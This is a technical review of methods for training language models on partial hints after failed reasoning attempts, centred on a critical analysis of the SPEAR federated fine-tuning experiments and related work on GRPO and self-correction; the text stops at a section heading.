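# Training language models on partial hints about their own failed reasoning

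## Background: failed attempts, partial hints and training signals

Training on partial hints teaches a language model from problems it fails to solve. After the model gets a problem wrong, a supervisor reveals part of a correct answer, the model tries again, and a training step makes the better attempt more likely. Most of the work concerns mathematics, where a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one. The trainer also checks answers, allows extra attempts and discards the bad ones, so it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the hint.

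Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, print a school-level example. If n leaves remainder 2 on division by 7, what remainder does (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leave? Their model wrote n as 7k + 2, correctly reduced the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, and then gave the remainder of 192 as 1. The right answer is 3, because 192 = 27 · 7 + 3. A supervisor could reveal any of these:

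- the first words of a correct answer: "Since n leaves remainder 2, write…"
- the first lines of a solution: n = 7k + 2, so the product has the same remainder as 4 · 6 · 8
- a correction of the wrong step: 192 leaves remainder 3, not 1
- the final answer alone: 3

In this example, the first words and the first lines only repeat what the model had already got right, so a retry would succeed by luck, if at all. The correction reveals the whole answer because the mistake is in the last line. The bare answer comes with no reasoning, so the model has to find steps that lead to 3 or write steps that end in 3 without justifying it. How much a hint reveals therefore depends on both its type and where the attempt went wrong. The SPEAR experiments use first words and solution openings as hints, while STaR, a 2022 method, uses the final answer.

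A model's reasoning trace is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, and a failed trace is one that ends in a wrong answer or stops making progress. A partial hint reveals only part of the correct answer or its reasoning. The hint usually comes from a reference solution, which is a known correct solution available only during training. Anything the model sees only in training is called privileged information. The unhinted prompt is the problem alone, and the hinted prompt is the problem with the hint added. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the model.

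### Two ways to train on an attempt

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt x and a target text y and adjusts the model's parameters to make y more probable given x. Models generate text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The SFT loss is the sum of −log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens of y, where π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to token y_t given the prompt and the earlier tokens of y.

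When a reference solution exists, training a model on all of it instead of using hints can make the model worse. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 17.8% to 8.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 37.8% to 23.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.8% to 41.5% for Qwen3-4B, which they attribute to overfitting. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, add that reference solutions are often terse or in a style the model would rarely produce, so training on them leads to superficial imitation.

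Fine-tuning on human-written solutions does not always lower average accuracy. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks slightly, from 38.4% to 40.4%. But pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, fell from 58.1% to 53.8%.

Reinforcement learning has the model write attempts and rewards the good ones. In the version relevant here, a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training is on-policy, meaning the text is sampled from the model's own current distribution, so the model never has to imitate another source's style.

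The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the trainer samples a group of G rollouts, commonly 8 or 16, and computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

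### Why failed problems teach nothing unaided

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Such a set of rollouts is a zero-signal group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G for k correct rollouts out of G. The update is therefore largest when half the rollouts are correct.

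Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability p. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is about 8% when p = 0.01 and about 94% when p = 0.3. A trainer could instead keep sampling until at least one attempt is right and one is wrong, which takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average (*Single-stream Policy Optimization*, 2025).

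| Success rate p | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Average attempts until one is right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never happens |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 4 |

A common fix is to discard unanimous groups and sample other problems in their place. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this, which raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But discarding these groups also means the model doesn't train on problems it always fails.

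The share of problems affected varies widely. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. At G = 8, 44% of groups would carry no signal, and at G = 64, 17% still would. These figures include both problems that are too easy and problems that are too hard; the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. In a full GRPO run by Liao and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct trace for 40.2% of the training problems, compared with 1.3% for the stronger Qwen3-4B. Adding hints cut those shares to 30.0% and 1.0%, and raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 2.0 points for the weaker model and 1.3 for the stronger. The stronger model improved even though hints helped it solve hardly any new problems, perhaps because a problem solved once in a run can still produce all-wrong groups at other steps.

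Without hints, reinforcement learning works mainly on problems the model can already solve some of the time. Nath and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that most of the test problems the models newly solved were ones the untrained models had solved at least once in 16 tries.

If a hint raises the success rate p from 1% to 30%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures rises from 8% to 94%. A hint that raises p to 100% doesn't help, because all eight attempts again have the same outcome. Liao and colleagues show that the ideal hint brings p close to one half. A fair test compares hinted attempts with the same effort put into more unhinted ones. Phan and colleagues prove that, for an equal number of rollouts, adding hinted retries is more likely to produce a correct trace exactly when one hinted attempt succeeds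 more often than one unhinted attempt. Most informative hints should meet this condition, but the proof doesn't cover whether training on the correct trace helps once the hint is removed.

### What retrying achieved without outside help

A simpler remedy would be to ask the model to review its answer and try again, without a hint. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on models of the time and found that it lowered their accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%.

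Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains reported in earlier papers to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop retrying. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. The procedure stopped as soon as the answer was right, so a retry could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Any hint method that uses the known answer to choose which attempts to redo gets the same benefit, even if the hints themselves don't help. Extra attempts also help on their own. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of a model with a majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

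Kumar and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to correct its own answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt but only 41.4% after reviewing its work. After they fine-tuned it on pairs of wrong and right answers, it scored 52.4% at the first attempt and 54.2% after review. The model had mostly learned to leave its answers alone. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 3.6% of problems, down from 15.8%, but the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts, with no answer changing from right to wrong or wrong to right.

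Their own method, SCoRe, applies reinforcement learning to both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Its accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. (The model in the remainder example was trained with SCoRe, and it found the right answer after a retry prompt that said only that there might be an error.) The second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 11.2. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong first attempts to correct, and it corrected about one in seven of them, compared with one in ten for the original model.

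Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) later reported more favorable results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the reasoning traces of open-weight models and found that the models, including those without special training in long reasoning, could often recover within the same answer. A planted error may be easier to catch than a model's own, since the model gave its own error a high enough probability to generate it.

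*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2023) classifies correction methods partly by where the feedback comes from and whether it is applied during training, during generation or afterwards. When a model is asked to review its answer, the feedback comes from the model itself, after generation. A partial hint comes from outside the model and is used in training, which raises a problem that plain retrying does not have.

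### Which prompt goes into the loss

After a hinted retry succeeds, the trainer has a problem x, a hint h and a correct trace y, and must decide which prompt to put in front of y when computing the loss.

One option is to raise π(y | x), training the model to produce the corrected text from the unhinted prompt, as it will have to in use. Phan and colleagues choose this because they expect a model trained on hinted prompts to rely on hints. Their method runs ordinary reinforcement learning on unhinted rollouts and adds an SFT term only for hinted retries that score higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem.

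The model wrote y with the hint in view, so y may rely on information that is missing once the hint is removed. For example, a trace might open by stating that 192 leaves remainder 3, which follows naturally from the correction but has no basis without it. Enough training on such traces could train a model to produce claims it has not derived. In reinforcement learning, sampling with the hint and training without it also makes the data off-policy. The standard remedy is an importance weight, which rescales each token by the ratio of its current probability without the hint to its probability with the hint at the time of sampling. Nath and colleagues use this weight in their method, Guide, and so does *Beacon* (2026), a method for visual reasoning.

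Nath and colleagues found that training was unstable when they left the hint out of the denominator. It also diverged after about 50 steps when they kept GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability. With both issues fixed, and with hints given only on problems where every attempt had failed, Guide averaged 51.0% on seven benchmarks, against 49.3% for plain GRPO. Guide also draws extra rollouts for each failed problem, so some of that lead may come from the additional sampling. When they gave hints on every problem, accuracy dropped to 41.0%, well below training without hints.

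The other option is to keep the hint in the prompt and raise π(y | x, h). Sampling and the loss then use the same prompt, so training stays on-policy, but the model trains with a hint it won't have in use. The hope is that the skill carries over, since the same parameters produce the answer either way. Liao and colleagues compared the two options on Qwen3-4B, with about 4,500 very hard problems. They sampled with hints in both runs and changed only the prompt in the loss. The hinted prompt gave 59.2% and the unhinted prompt 56.5%. This is one model and one problem set, and they describe no importance weight for the unhinted loss, so the result is stronger evidence against the naive form of that loss than against the general idea.

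Whether the skill carries over probably depends on the hint. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also train on the hinted prompt. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, they contrast a suggestion to try factoring with a hint that writes out x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). A model might well have thought of factoring by itself, but the second hint does the critical step for it, and the model might almost never write the correct traces that follow without that hint. They measure this with hint reliance, log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x), which is how much more probable a correct trace is with the hint than without it.

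### Two senses of "partial"

A partial hint can be made by revealing only part of a complete solution. Phan and colleagues cut the reference solution into segments with equal character counts and reveal one more each time the model fails. Liao and colleagues have the model itself compress the reference solution into a short plan. Nath and colleagues have GPT-4o write hints for problems that come with human solutions.

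A hint can also be partial because the person giving it knows only part of the answer. A mathematician may see that a step in a long proof is wrong without being able to finish the proof, and a programmer may have some failing tests and no working program. Supervisors are in the same position when a model attempts problems they cannot solve. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that even strong models could not fix their programs from test cases that lacked the desired outcomes.

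Most experiments use hints cut from complete solutions. An experimenter who has the full solution knows that the hint leads to a solution, and can reveal more until the model succeeds. Someone with only a fragment can do neither, and may not be able to check the final answer. The experiments are evidence about this harder case only to the extent that their results came from the hint itself and not from access to the complete solution.

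## First words, solution openings and supporting facts: the SPEAR experiments

*Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPEAR, a training method for someone who can see that an answer is wrong and knows part of the right one, but cannot supply the rest. After each wrong answer, SPEAR gives the model a hint, has it try again, and trains it on the result. In the experiments, a program with the answer key replaces this person and takes most of its hints from complete answers.

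The setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updated parameters to a central server. Such devices have little memory, so Lee and colleagues used two small models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained only a small set of added parameters. They simulated 50 devices, and in each round the server averaged the updates from three or five of them, giving more weight to devices that had collected more correct answers. They also tested a single device, where the hints work the same way.

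### What each hint gives away

ARC-Challenge has science questions with four options. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best continues a short passage. MathMCQA has multiple-choice competition math questions, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several facts to answer.

| Dataset | What the model writes | Hint after a wrong answer | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
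| ARC-Challenge | One letter | First two or three words of the correct option | Nothing, if the options begin differently |
| HellaSwag | One letter | First two or three words of the correct option | Nothing, if the options begin differently |
| MathMCQA | Reasoning, then a letter | First three lines of the solution or 300 characters, whichever is shorter | The rest of the solution |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning, then yes or no | Half of the supporting facts | Nothing, since only one other answer exists |

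The retry prompt also names the rejected answer and includes an instruction not to repeat it. Every StrategyQA question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that wrongly answered yes can now answer no without reading the facts. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the question in the title of the paper that introduced the dataset, half the facts might be the century in which Aristotle lived. That could improve the reasoning the model writes, but the model doesn't need it to find the answer.

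With four equally likely options, the model starts with two bits of uncertainty. Learning that one option is wrong removes 0.4 of a bit. Opening words that fit only one option remove the remaining 1.6 bits, so the hint gives away the answer. If the options were "luster", "mass", "weight" and "hardness", the first two or three words would include the entire correct option. The hint reveals less when several options begin alike, and nothing if all four share their first three words. Lee and colleagues don't report how often options begin alike. A person who can quote the opening of the correct option presumably knows which option is correct, so these two datasets are a poor model of partial knowledge.

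The mathematics hints are closer to what such a person might have. Suppose the question is to find the smallest positive x, in degrees, for which cos(4x) = −1/2. A solution might start with the fact that the cosine first reaches −1/2 at 120°, so 4x = 120°. A model that hadn't found this angle would then only need to divide by four to get 30°. The hint would mostly repeat the work of a model that had found 120° but hadn't divided. The 300-character rule limits only the hint's length, so a very short solution could appear in full, including the answer.

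### From a wrong answer to a training example

For each problem, SPEAR works as follows:

1. The model answers the problem. If the answer is right, the trainer adds the problem and the answer to a "win set".
2. If the answer is wrong, the trainer adds the failed attempt and a hint to the prompt, and the model tries again. If the retry also fails, the model gets one more, with its latest attempt in the prompt in place of the first.
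3. If a retry succeeds, the trainer puts the corrected text in the win set under the original problem, leaving out the hint and the failed attempt. The first wrong answer goes into a "lose set" with weight 1.
4. If both retries fail, the first wrong answer goes into the lose set with weight 0.5, and the trainer discards the retries.

The model then trains on both sets, making the winning texts more probable and parts of the losing ones less probable.

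Lee and colleagues justify the two weights by saying that a successful retry is stronger evidence that the first answer was wrong. That makes sense when a user with unreliable judgment evaluates the answers. In the experiments, however, the program compares each answer with the key, so a first answer marked wrong is equally certain to be wrong whether or not a retry fixed it.

For the letter-only datasets, the corrected text in the third step is a single letter, so each training example is a question with its correct letter, the same as in an ordinary labelled dataset. The hint can change how many of the failed questions produce such an example, but it can't make the example any better.

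On MathMCQA and StrategyQA, the corrected text includes reasoning, so the hint can also affect the quality of that reasoning. SPEAR trains the model to produce the reasoning from the prompt without the hint, as Phan and colleagues do, and uses no importance weight to account for the hint. As described earlier, the text may then depend on something missing from the prompt. For example, a retry could mention the previous mistake, which would teach the model to mention mistakes it hasn't made.

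### The penalty on wrong answers

The loss for the win set, L_win, is the ordinary SFT loss on the unhinted prompt. The loss for the lose set, L_lose, lowers the probability of tokens in the wrong answer:

L = λ_w · L_win + λ_l · L_lose

L_lose = −α · Σ 1[p_i > μ] · log(1 − p_i), averaged over the lose set

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i of the wrong answer, again without the hint, and α is the weight of 1 or 0.5 from the steps above. The indicator 1[p_i > μ] is 1 if p_i exceeds the threshold μ and 0 otherwise. The sum in L_lose covers only the last τ tokens. The main runs use λ_w = 1, λ_l = 0.1 and μ = 0.3. The tail length τ is 32 tokens on MathMCQA and 24 on StrategyQA, and on the other two datasets the penalty covers the whole answer.

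If a token in a wrong answer has probability 0.8, it is above the threshold and its penalty is −log(1 − 0.8) = 1.61. This is the full penalty, with α = 1. With α = 0.5 it is 0.80. Multiplying by λ_l gives contributions of 0.16 and 0.08 to the total loss, before averaging. A token with probability 0.99 would have a penalty of 4.61 at full weight, and one with probability 0.25 would have none.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop language models from repeating themselves. They took the tokens to suppress from the text the model had already generated. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version in which the model writes a continuation and the trainer penalizes tokens in repeated phrases. SPEAR applies the same formula to wrong answers, where it is harder to know which tokens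 caused the error because most words in a failed solution may be fine.

Lee and colleagues restrict the penalty to the end of the text because they expect errors to concentrate there. But the prompts for MathMCQA and StrategyQA require the last line to be "Answer:" followed by the model's choice, so the last few tokens are mostly the final answer. The penalty probably acts on that choice more than on the faulty reasoning before it. This fits their test of different penalty lengths, in which covering more of the reasoning didn't help. Llama scored 55.89% on MathMCQA when the penalty covered the last 8 tokens, 55.13% with the last 64 and 54.43% with the last 128.

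The threshold made little difference between 0.1 and 0.9, except at 0.5, where Qwen averaged 63.23% on ARC-Challenge with a standard deviation of 21.81 across three runs. It averaged at least 75% at the other settings. Raising the penalty's weight, λ_l, from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered MathMCQA accuracy from 56.70% to 52.35% for Llama and from 59.07% to 51.10% for Qwen.

Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far training separates right answers from wrong ones. They define a margin M as the average log-probability per token of the right text minus that of the penalized tokens in the wrong text. If the total loss is at most ε, then

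M ≥ h(μ) − ε · [1/(λ_w · |y⁺|) + 1/(λ_l · α · |T|)]

where |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the right text and |T| the number of penalized tokens. The constant h(μ) is log 4, about 1.39, for thresholds up to 0.5, and log(1/(μ(1 − μ))) for higher ones. The proof takes one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, and it assumes that every token in the tail has a probability above the threshold. An extension covers batches of several answers and counts only the tokens above the threshold.

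They conclude that the margin reaches at least log 4 as the loss goes to zero, and that a higher threshold guarantees a larger margin. Neither can happen at the settings they used, because the theorem assumes that every penalized token has a probability above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, each penalized token's log-probability is above −1.20. The right text's log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the margin must be below 1.20, which is less than log 4. At a threshold of 0.9, h(μ) is 2.41 but the margin cannot exceed 0.11. The inequality still holds, because the loss cannot approach zero while those tokens stay above the threshold. The theorem also covers only the training texts, so it has no direct bearing on accuracy. In practice, the penalty lowers a confident wrong token's probability until it falls below the threshold, and then switches off.

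### Accuracy against the other methods

Lee and colleagues compared SPEAR with four alternatives. Feedback SFT uses the same hints and win set but does not penalize wrong answers. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described above. OPSD is a form of self-distillation, which trains the model without the hint to match the same model with the hint. RLTF-SD combines self-distillation with reinforcement learning. The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

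| Model and method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MathMCQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, SPEAR | 69.17 | 86.72 | 56.70 | 65.84 | 69.61 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Feedback SFT | 67.95 | 84.60 | 48.60 | 49.49 | 62.66 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GRPO | 65.70 | 75.99 | 40.20 | 49.34 | 57.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RLTF-SD | 63.28 | 60.05 | 44.70 | 51.58 | 54.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SPEAR | 76.93 | 80.65 | 59.07 | 66.08 | 70.68 |
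| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Feedback SFT | 73.89 | 76.14 | 54.93 | 50.51 | 63.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 76.30 | 79.00 | 50.87 | 51.38 | 64.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RLTF-SD | 75.03 | 60.65 | 44.70 | 54.29 | 58.67 |

SPEAR has the highest score in every column for both models. It beats Feedback SFT by about 7 points on average. Both methods use the hints, so this lead measures the effect of the penalty. Nearly three fifths of the lead comes from StrategyQA.

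The models trained with Feedback SFT almost certainly collapsed to giving the same answer to every StrategyQA question, rather than learning the task weakly. In a separate run with 100 devices and less evenly distributed data, Feedback SFT scored 51.53% with Llama and 48.47% with Qwen. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no. The averages in the table, 49.49% and 50.51%, are consistent with three runs in which two had one of these scores and the third had the other. Such runs would also produce the reported standard deviation of 1.76.

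The penalty would work against such a collapse. A model that always answers yes gives "yes" a probability p near 1, and −log(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so every question whose answer is no produces a large penalty. This benefit comes from knowing which final answers were wrong and has little to do with learning from partial hints.

The penalty raised scores much less when training didn't collapse. In the centralized run, equivalent to having one device, Feedback SFT with Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 66.81% on StrategyQA and SPEAR scored 67.47%. Averaged over the four datasets, SPEAR scored 73.39% and Feedback SFT 71.39%. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SPEAR averaged 78.06% and Feedback SFT 77.52%. Feedback SFT did better on StrategyQA, 73.87% to 69.65%, while SPEAR was 4.9 points ahead on MathMCQA. With the newer Qwen3.5-2B, SPEAR led by 3.5 points on average, but four fifths of that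 lead came from StrategyQA, where Feedback SFT again scored 48.47%.

A second retry raised Llama's average only slightly, from 69.10% to 69.61%. Qwen's average rose from 68.09% to 70.68%, almost entirely because its StrategyQA score rose from 56.72% to 66.08%. The one-retry StrategyQA score has a standard deviation of 6.44, so one or more of those runs may also have drifted toward a single answer.

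The tables don't include the models' accuracy before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The share of problems needing a retry fell during training, which suggests that the models improved. Published scores for the models before SPEAR training are only a rough guide, because prompts and scoring differ. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports scores of 54.7% on ARC-Challenge and 67.9% on HellaSwag for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, well below the 76.93% and 80.65% after SPEAR.

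The Llama results are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues don't specify which version of Llama-3.2-3B they started from. Meta's benchmark table, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists 69.1% on ARC-Challenge for the base version, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. The version that Meta trained to follow instructions scored 78.6% with no examples, and 69.8% on HellaSwag. After SPEAR, Llama scored 69.17% on ARC-Challenge and 86.72% on HellaSwag. If SPEAR started from the instruction-following version, it may not have improved the ARC-Challenge score, and may even have lowered it.

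The reinforcement learning and self-distillation baselines are weak for reasons that have little to do with hints. Memory limits kept GRPO's groups to two rollouts on MathMCQA and StrategyQA and four on the other datasets. For a problem the model solves 30% of the time, a group of two contains both a success and a failure with probability 42%, compared with 75% for a group of four and 94% for the usual eight. Even at the ideal success rate of 50%, half of all pairs have two matching outcomes and so provide no training signal. Lee and colleagues can fairly reply that a phone would face the same limits, and they show that SPEAR usually trains faster too. But the comparison doesn't show that hinted retries beat reinforcement learning with ordinary group sizes. Even with these small groups, GRPO beat SPEAR on two of the four datasets in the Qwen experiments with 100 devices, by 76.45% to 70.77%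 on ARC-Challenge and by 48.95% to 47.24% on MathMCQA.

OPSD did far worse, with about 25% on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and exactly 0% on MathMCQA and StrategyQA. Random yes-or-no guessing would get about half the StrategyQA questions right, so a score of zero means the model had stopped producing answers the scoring program could read. Lee and colleagues suggest that small models write poor or badly formatted text even with the hint, and that OPSD trains them to copy this text whether or not the answer is right. This explanation is plausible, but a run that produces no readable answers is not a useful baseline for self-distillation.

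A better-matched baseline, added later, was a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This version used the satisfactory and unsatisfactory answers collected during training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it averaged 53.76%, compared with 70.68% for SPEAR. On MathMCQA it scored 31.25%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Replacing the hint with general advice

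Isolating the hint's contribution requires removing the hint while keeping the retries, the checking and the penalty. Lee and colleagues ran two experiments that come close to this. In the first, they replaced the hint with a critique that was the same for every problem in a dataset. For MathMCQA, it amounts to "find the first unjustified step, recompute from there and compare the result with every option". The critiques differ between datasets (the one for HellaSwag recommends checking the order of events and physical plausibility) but contain nothing about the particular problem. The model is still told that its answer was wrong, and on the four-option datasets the critique ends with an instruction not to choose that answer again.

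The second experiment replaced 20% of the hints' content with random, irrelevant text. Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.68% to 70.56% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 69.61% to 68.81% for Llama. Because most of the hint content survives, this tests tolerance for errors and can't show that the content is unnecessary. It is also unclear how 20% noise would apply to a hint of two or three words.

Before any training, they measured how often each model corrected itself under each kind of feedback.

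| Model and feedback | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MathMCQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, hint | 28.2% | 19.5% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, critique | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B, hint | 34.6% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 45.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B, critique | 22.9% | 22.4% | 10.4% | 35.9% |

The hint led to more corrections than general advice in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Qwen on MathMCQA, where general advice did better than the opening of the solution. The hint helped most on ARC-Challenge, which is expected when the hint identifies the answer.

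All of these numbers are low, but how low depends on what they are percentages of, which Lee and colleagues don't define. Suppose they are shares of the failed attempts. A model that picked at random among the three remaining letters would be right 33% of the time with one retry and 56% with two, since the second retry rules out only the latest wrong answer (1/3 + 2/3 · 1/3 = 5/9). Only Llama's 34.6% on ARC-Challenge exceeds 33%. On StrategyQA, switching answers would succeed every time, but the models succeeded less than half the time. On this reading, the models often repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong, or wrote something unreadable, even when given the correct option's first words.

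The percentages could instead be shares of all problems, including those the model got right at first. That would make the StrategyQA figures easy to explain, because a model that is right about half the time and switches its answer whenever it is wrong would correct nearly 50% of all problems. This reading would also mean that Llama's first attempts on ARC-Challenge were right at most 65.4% of the time. That is somewhat below both of Meta's published scores, but possible given the different prompts.

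For mathematics, both readings lead to the same conclusion. A random guess among the three remaining letters would be right a third of the time. If Qwen's hinted retries did at least that well, and 12.6% of all problems were corrected failures, then at most 37.8% of its first attempts failed. Its accuracy before training would then be at least 62.2%, higher than its 59.07% after training. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 61.6% before training, against 56.70% after. So unless SPEAR made both models worse at mathematics, their hinted retries did no better than random guessing. In that case, some of the "corrected" solutions in the win set must be wrong reasoning that happened to end in the right letter, because the program checks only the letter.

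The results are different after training. The next table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was after training with hints than after training with critiques.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MathMCQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.4 | +9.6 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −7.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +0.2 | −0.3 | +13.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 |

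Llama did slightly better with general advice (70.61% on average) than with hints (69.61%), while Qwen3.5-2B did clearly better with hints (70.73% against 65.09%). The results differed fairly consistently by type of dataset. Hints did better in all six comparisons where the model writes out its reasoning, though sometimes by very little. They made almost no difference where the model writes only a letter, except in one case where the result was worse.

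On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected 28.2% of its wrong answers with the hint and 16.1% with the critique, but the extra examples didn't raise accuracy. This is as one would expect from the way SPEAR builds its training examples, since every correction produced the same kind of example, a question with its correct letter. A program checked each answer to determine the labels, and the hint only helped collect them a little faster.

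The best evidence that the content of a hint matters comes from MathMCQA. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 49.44% after training with critiques, 59.07% with hints and 56.56% with noisy hints. For Qwen3.5-2B, the three scores were 40.62%, 54.38% and 54.72%. Both kinds of hint therefore beat critiques by more than 7 points on both models. Removing the penalty lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score on this dataset by only 1.8 points, compared with 13.8 for removing the hint.

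Qwen2.5-1.5B initially corrected fewer mathematics problems with hints, so hints can't have helped it by producing more corrections at that stage. More likely, they produced better ones. A retry that starts from the first lines of a real solution contains some correct mathematics, but one that follows general advice may reach the right letter without any. Lee and colleagues didn't examine the reasoning in the corrected texts, which would have settled the matter. Llama is a counterexample, since its results were nearly equal, at 56.70% with hints and 56.38% with critiques.

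The StrategyQA results are weaker evidence. Qwen3.5-2B scored 59.83% with hints, 50.95% with critiques and 51.52% with noisy hints. The last two scores are very close to the 51.53% a model gets by always giving the more common answer. If those runs collapsed, the 8.9-point gap between hints and critiques reflects whether training stayed stable, and may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs for the weaker kinds of feedback, so it's hard to rule out chance here or to explain Llama's 7-point loss on ARC-Challenge.

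Even the critique gives the model more than another attempt. It shows that the model's answer was wrong, which rules out one option on a four-option question. The experiments don't include a run in which the model attempts the problem up to three times from the original prompt and trains on the first success, so they can't separate the effect of being told "wrong" from the effect of extra attempts.

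### Programming problems and the imagined user

Lee and colleagues also tried SPEAR without partial hints on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems in which any program that passes the tests counts as correct. When a program failed a test, the model received general advice to check boundary cases and return values. If the program crashed or could not run, the feedback included the type of error or the approximate line number, making it more specific than the critiques on the other datasets.

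Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 40.6% of the problems after training with SPEAR, 37.2% with Feedback SFT, 24.5% with the DPO variant, 40.8% with GRPO and 44.0% with RLTF-SD. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists a higher score, 60.2%, for the untrained base model, but under a different prompt and test procedure. The untrained model's score in SPEAR's own setup is again missing, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the five methods helped.

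Lee and colleagues discount the results of GRPO and RLTF-SD because those methods need privileged information during training. But SPEAR also needs someone to run the hidden tests to decide whether a program goes into the win set or the lose set. Their better argument is that SPEAR's signal is only a yes or no, which a user could give without having a solution in mind. This is reasonable for programs, since a user can often see that a program doesn't do what they wanted.

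It is less reasonable for a science or mathematics question, where a user who doesn't know the answer may not notice that the model got it wrong. SPEAR would then add the wrong answer to the win set and train on it at full weight. If the model's first attempts are right half the time and the user accepts one wrong answer in five, the first attempts at 100 problems add 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones to the win set. One in six of those examples is then wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant or contradictory hints could leave the model with few correct answers to learn from. Their noise experiment corrupts the hints but still checks answers without error.

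## How much of the feedback models use when they retry

Before training, SPEAR's two small models corrected between 12.6% and 46.3% of their errors when given a hint, depending on the dataset. A failed retry produces no corrected trace to train on. Larger models with better feedback correct more of their errors but still leave many uncorrected, even when the feedback comes from a model that can see the full solution.

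### Ten rounds of feedback from a model that knows the answer

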